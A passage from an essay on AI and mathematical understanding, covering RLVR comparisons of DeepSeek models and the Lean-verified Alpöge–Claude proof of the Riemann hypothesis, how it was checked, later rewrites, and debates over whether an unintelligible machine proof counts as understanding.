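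The rule can also be abused, because a defender can always suggest another excuse. An excuse is more useful if it makes a testable prediction. If slips are the problem, shorter puzzles or single steps should remove the failure, and for the Tower of Hanoi they do. If confusing wording is the problem, clearer wording should help. Even passing every consistency test and solving every changed problem would not be conclusive evidence of understanding, as Block's lookup machine shows.

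None of the main studies isolates the effect of RLVR. Vafa et al. and Nanda et al. used no reinforcement learning. Shojaee et al. compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, but these are two ways of using the same trained model. Their comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1 comes closer to isolating the effect, because both models were trained from the same base model. Averaged over the puzzles, the reasoning versions did better at medium difficulty, even when the ordinary versions could use the same total number of tokens on repeated attempts. On easy puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better, and on the hardest ones both failed.

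Mancoridis and colleagues tested the same two DeepSeek models, with mixed results. R1 was more consistent than V3 about its own examples (0.04 against 0.13, where lower scores are better) and somewhat better at classifying, though the difference in classifying could be chance. The two models wrote examples about equally well. R1 was worse at editing examples (0.52 against 0.36) and at writing, answering and grading its own questions (0.50 against 0.38). If RLVR had deepened R1's grasp of these concepts in general, more of the scores should have improved. But R1's training also included imitation of worked reasoning, and its checked problems had little to do with concepts such as slant rhyme. A fairer test would train copies of one base model with and without RLVR, then give both altered problems from the subject of the training.

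## Machine-checked proofs that mathematicians cannot follow

A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has written, which gives unsolved problems one advantage over familiar puzzles as tests. The Riemann hypothesis was unsolved until Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. Proof-checking programs accepted the proof within a day, but mathematicians still can't say why it works. So far, there is a firm answer only to whether the theorem is true, and not to the separate questions of whether Claude understands the proof and whether people do.

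### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but they appear irregularly. A standard formula estimates that there are 37,607,950,281 primes below one trillion. The true count is 37,607,912,018, which is 38,263 fewer. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error for primes up to x stays below √x × log x / (8π) for all but very small x. When x is a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million.

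Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers s. This function encodes the primes, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. It equals zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave from a zero to the right of the line would grow faster than the limit above allows.

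Alpöge and Claude also proved a more general version that covers primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge announced the result on 20 November in a four-page note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's work on a related problem, which reduces to counting the points on a curve. Stepanov's method uses a function that has a repeated zero at every point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated ten times at each point, there can be at most ten points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

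Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques from a simplified version of the problem and worked out which full-scale situation resembled it. A chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, took the place of repeated zeros. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

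The note dates the main steps from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge and Claude had already worked together on other mathematics for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that *Quanta*'s reporter contrasted this repeated expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. It is hard to judge how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed, because the account comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

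Alpöge published no paper, only 175,187 files of Lean code with about 17 million lines. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The note put the written version at over 250,000 pages and called it inappropriate to post such "slop". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted three days later that the figure was a joke. The draft has about 60,000 pages, and he had deliberately made the proof long because he didn't think he could produce anything readable anyway. Even at five minutes a page for eight hours a day, the draft would take 625 days to read.

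### What the checks established

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Yes. Lean's library, Mathlib, already contained it, and experts had examined it carefully. |
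| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it without errors. |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Yes. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version. |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. |

The first answer depends on human judgement, but people had to examine only a short statement and its definitions, not 17 million lines. The statement in Mathlib is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

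Other checks ruled out subtler problems. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirms that the Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official ones byte for byte. The proof also depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. If Alpöge and Claude had filled a gap with Lean's placeholder for missing proofs, it would have appeared as an extra axiom. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), one of the independent checkers went through all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the main theorems need.

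Two checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. The Riemann hypothesis is now about as certain as anything in mathematics, because it could be wrong only if several programs, written by different people in different programming languages, all failed to detect the same error.

By contrast, another proof of the same hypothesis was readable but incorrect. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page draft, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

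A machine-checked proof can also come with a written explanation that the machine has not checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof. In such cases the Lean check confirms the theorem but not the written argument. Readers still have to check that argument separately, because it could contain a mistake that the code avoids.

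### Why a valid proof may explain very little

The sum of the first three odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5, is 9, or 3². Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n² for every n from 1 to 100. One proof calculates all 100 sums. Another uses the fact that going from n² to (n + 1)² adds 2n + 1, which is the next odd number. A proof checker accepts both, but only the second explains why the pattern holds and shows that it continues beyond 100.

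The Riemann proof covers infinitely many zeros, so it must contain general arguments and not only separate calculations. A successful check doesn't show which of those arguments are new, which are routine and which might solve other problems. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

People do know the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the proof into three stages:

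1. An estimate shows that certain sums over primes can't rise above a limit anywhere in some very long ranges of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums above that limit, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeta function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left as well, which leaves only the line itself.

The first stage contains the theta lifts and nearly all the difficulty, while the last two use well-understood methods. Someone who knows this outline has some explanatory understanding, since they can say what would follow if the estimate failed, but they can't say why it holds.

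### Whether Claude understands the proof

Lean would accept the same code if a random number generator had produced it, so its acceptance is not direct evidence of whether Claude understands the proof. That evidence has to come from how Claude found the proof and what it can do with it now.

The choice of √X is the best evidence in Alpöge's note for model-based understanding, at least of that part of the problem. Nobody had written down the answer, and a useful suggestion had to fit several parts of a long argument. The evidence would be weaker if Claude had tried many other lengths first, and it isn't clear from Alpöge's description whether it did. Lean also rejects failed attempts, so a system whose ideas are usually wrong can still make progress if it makes enough attempts.

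In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) gives a reason to doubt that models have much explanatory understanding. He uses them constantly, but finds that they spend paragraphs on elementary details and put the main point in a passing phrase. He was writing from personal experience in the autumn, before the Riemann proof. The models' problem could also be with writing rather than understanding.

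New questions about the proof would be more informative. Alpöge expects the method to extend to an even more general version of the hypothesis. Researchers could ask Claude, without access to Lean, which steps would carry over, which would fail and why, then check its predictions by attempting the proof. Correct predictions would be good evidence of explanatory understanding, though not for Searle, who could work through the Lean proof by hand without knowing what a prime is.

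RLVR with a proof checker may do little to encourage explanation, since a proof that works through the 100 separate sums would earn the same reward as one that gives the general argument. A longer proof gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so training puts some pressure on the model to keep proofs short, but none to make them clear to anyone else.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

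The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that mathematicians should demand more from a proof than formal validity. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A proof gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle go through it themselves.
2. They can only do this if the proof is intelligible and they can share its ideas with one another.
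3. The Riemann code gives them no such ideas, so it doesn't do what mathematicians need a proof to do.

The argument doesn't cast much doubt on the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and that many people regard formal proofs as the gold standard for certainty. Anyone with a suitable computer can also rerun the checks without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic, though they still have to trust the software. The argument is stronger as an account of what mathematicians have lost, since they can confirm that the proof works but can't yet use its ideas.

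De Toffoli and Duede also point to the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, professional guidelines that an interdisciplinary group published in June 2026. It calls on people using AI in mathematics to follow the principles of open science and to "affirm the humanity of authorship", but many think AI companies have ignored it.

The Lean code would count as a proof under David Hilbert's definition, a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, discusses this definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026). He calls the idea that mathematicians work this way "a convenient lie", since he knows of none who submitted a paper that strictly followed Hilbert's rules. He compares mathematics with software, where people routinely rely on programs that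 nobody understands. For example, a neural network can tell cats from dogs although no one can say exactly which lines and colours it uses.

Nesterov's comparison makes correct but unexplained theorems look less strange. But his claim that nobody can find the chess insight in a network's numbers is too strong, since grandmasters have learned new concepts from AlphaZero. Theorems also differ from image classifiers because mathematicians often want the method as much as the theorem, while people who use a classifier mostly want its answers.

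### What mathematicians want from a theorem

The mathematician William Thurston wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. David Bessis (2026) takes up this view in *The fall of the theorem economy* and distinguishes "official math", the formal derivation of theorems from axioms, from "secret math", the intuitions that lead people to the right ideas. One of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts to express it. He argues that mathematicians gave most of their credit for official math, even when secret math had been the real achievement.

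Proving a hard theorem has generally required understanding it. Grant Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that proofs have served as a proxy for human understanding, and that the proxy loses its value once machines can produce proofs without that understanding. He would give academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as proofs. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao called for less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof".

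Idrissi agrees with much of this but objects to treating every proof as a proxy for something else. Knowing that a statement is true can be very valuable even if nobody learns anything from its proof. The Riemann result is an example. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. That guarantee now holds, and people can rely on it without understanding theta lifts. Yet Idrissi also says he would consider the work unfinished if an AI settled a question he had worried about for years and he couldn't see why the answer was true.

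Both views seem right, but for different uses of a theorem. Someone applying Miller's test only needs the hypothesis to be true, while someone who wants to adapt the proof to another problem needs to understand it.

### Long human proofs

People wrote proofs that hardly anyone understands before machines did. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 authors, and few people have ever known all of it. De Toffoli and Duede themselves accept that mathematicians rely on one another's results outside their own specialities. For most mathematicians, then, the Riemann proof isn't so different from the proofs of other theorems they use on trust.

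The two proofs still differ for mathematics as a whole, because each part of the classification had at least one author who could explain it. For much of the Riemann proof, the only author who could do so may be Claude, whose explanations would themselves need checking. Readability is also a matter of degree. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* by how "digested" they were. One, about fluid flow, had both a readable proof and a Lean version. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last.

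### From 17 million lines to 76,000

People can also simplify a machine's proof. After AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recorded in October 2026.

The Riemann proof at first seemed harder to shorten. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes a volunteer project that tried deleting everything the final theorems did not use. The project could remove at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the original code, but it needed the rest, much of which developed established theories that Mathlib lacked.

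On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two complete rewrites that he had produced with colleagues and Claude.

| Version | Lines of code | Files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | about 17 million | 175,187 |
| Readable rewrite | about 300,000 | 801 |
| Compact rewrite | about 76,000 | 792 |

The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact rewrite compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer. Rubinstein confirmed that the rewrite proves exactly the same five theorems, and six checkers accepted it.

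Jay estimates that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, by scaling down the original's supposed 250,000 pages in proportion to the length of the code. With the true figure of 60,000 pages, the estimate falls to about 310. Neither number is reliable, because a line of code written to be as short as possible probably takes more explaining than a deliberately padded one. But the rewrite shows that the length of the first version was a poor guide to how complicated the proof had to be.

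### Whether a shorter proof is easier to understand

Stan Letovsky (2026) proposes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that compression is a large part of what makes a proof comprehensible. His doctoral thesis in the 1980s, on how a computer might understand programs, described a system that looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each with a single named operation from a library. Mathematicians do much the same when they define a concept. Without the word "prime", they would have to write "a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself" every time. Writing that phrase 100 times would take 1,300 words, while defining "prime" once and then using it 100 times takes 113.

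Letovsky's account fits what happened to the Riemann code. Deleting unused parts hardly shortened it, so most of the reduction must have come from finding shorter ways to do work that the proof needed. The account also suggests that AI systems could search the many equivalent versions of a proof for those that use familiar concepts and have the least repetition, with a proof checker to confirm that each version still proves the theorem.

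But the version meant for people is about four times as long as the compact one. Letovsky allows that size may not be the only criterion, and here it clearly isn't. Readers need signposts and an explanation of why each step is there, which make a text longer. Compression also helps only readers who already know the concepts in the library, so a short name like "theta lift" is no help to someone who hasn't learned what a theta lift is.

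Rubinstein is writing a human-readable guide to the proof for the zeta function with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November it had 265 pages. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two simpler estimates, then reduces the inequality to 13 statements in the language of classical number theory. It doesn't yet prove any of the 13 in full. The Lean proof is valid, so the statements are true, but readers of the guide still have to rely on the computer check for them.

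An earlier case gives some reason to expect that people will fill in the rest. An AI system had already proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through that proof, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". The proof of the full hypothesis will probably take longer to work through. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years.
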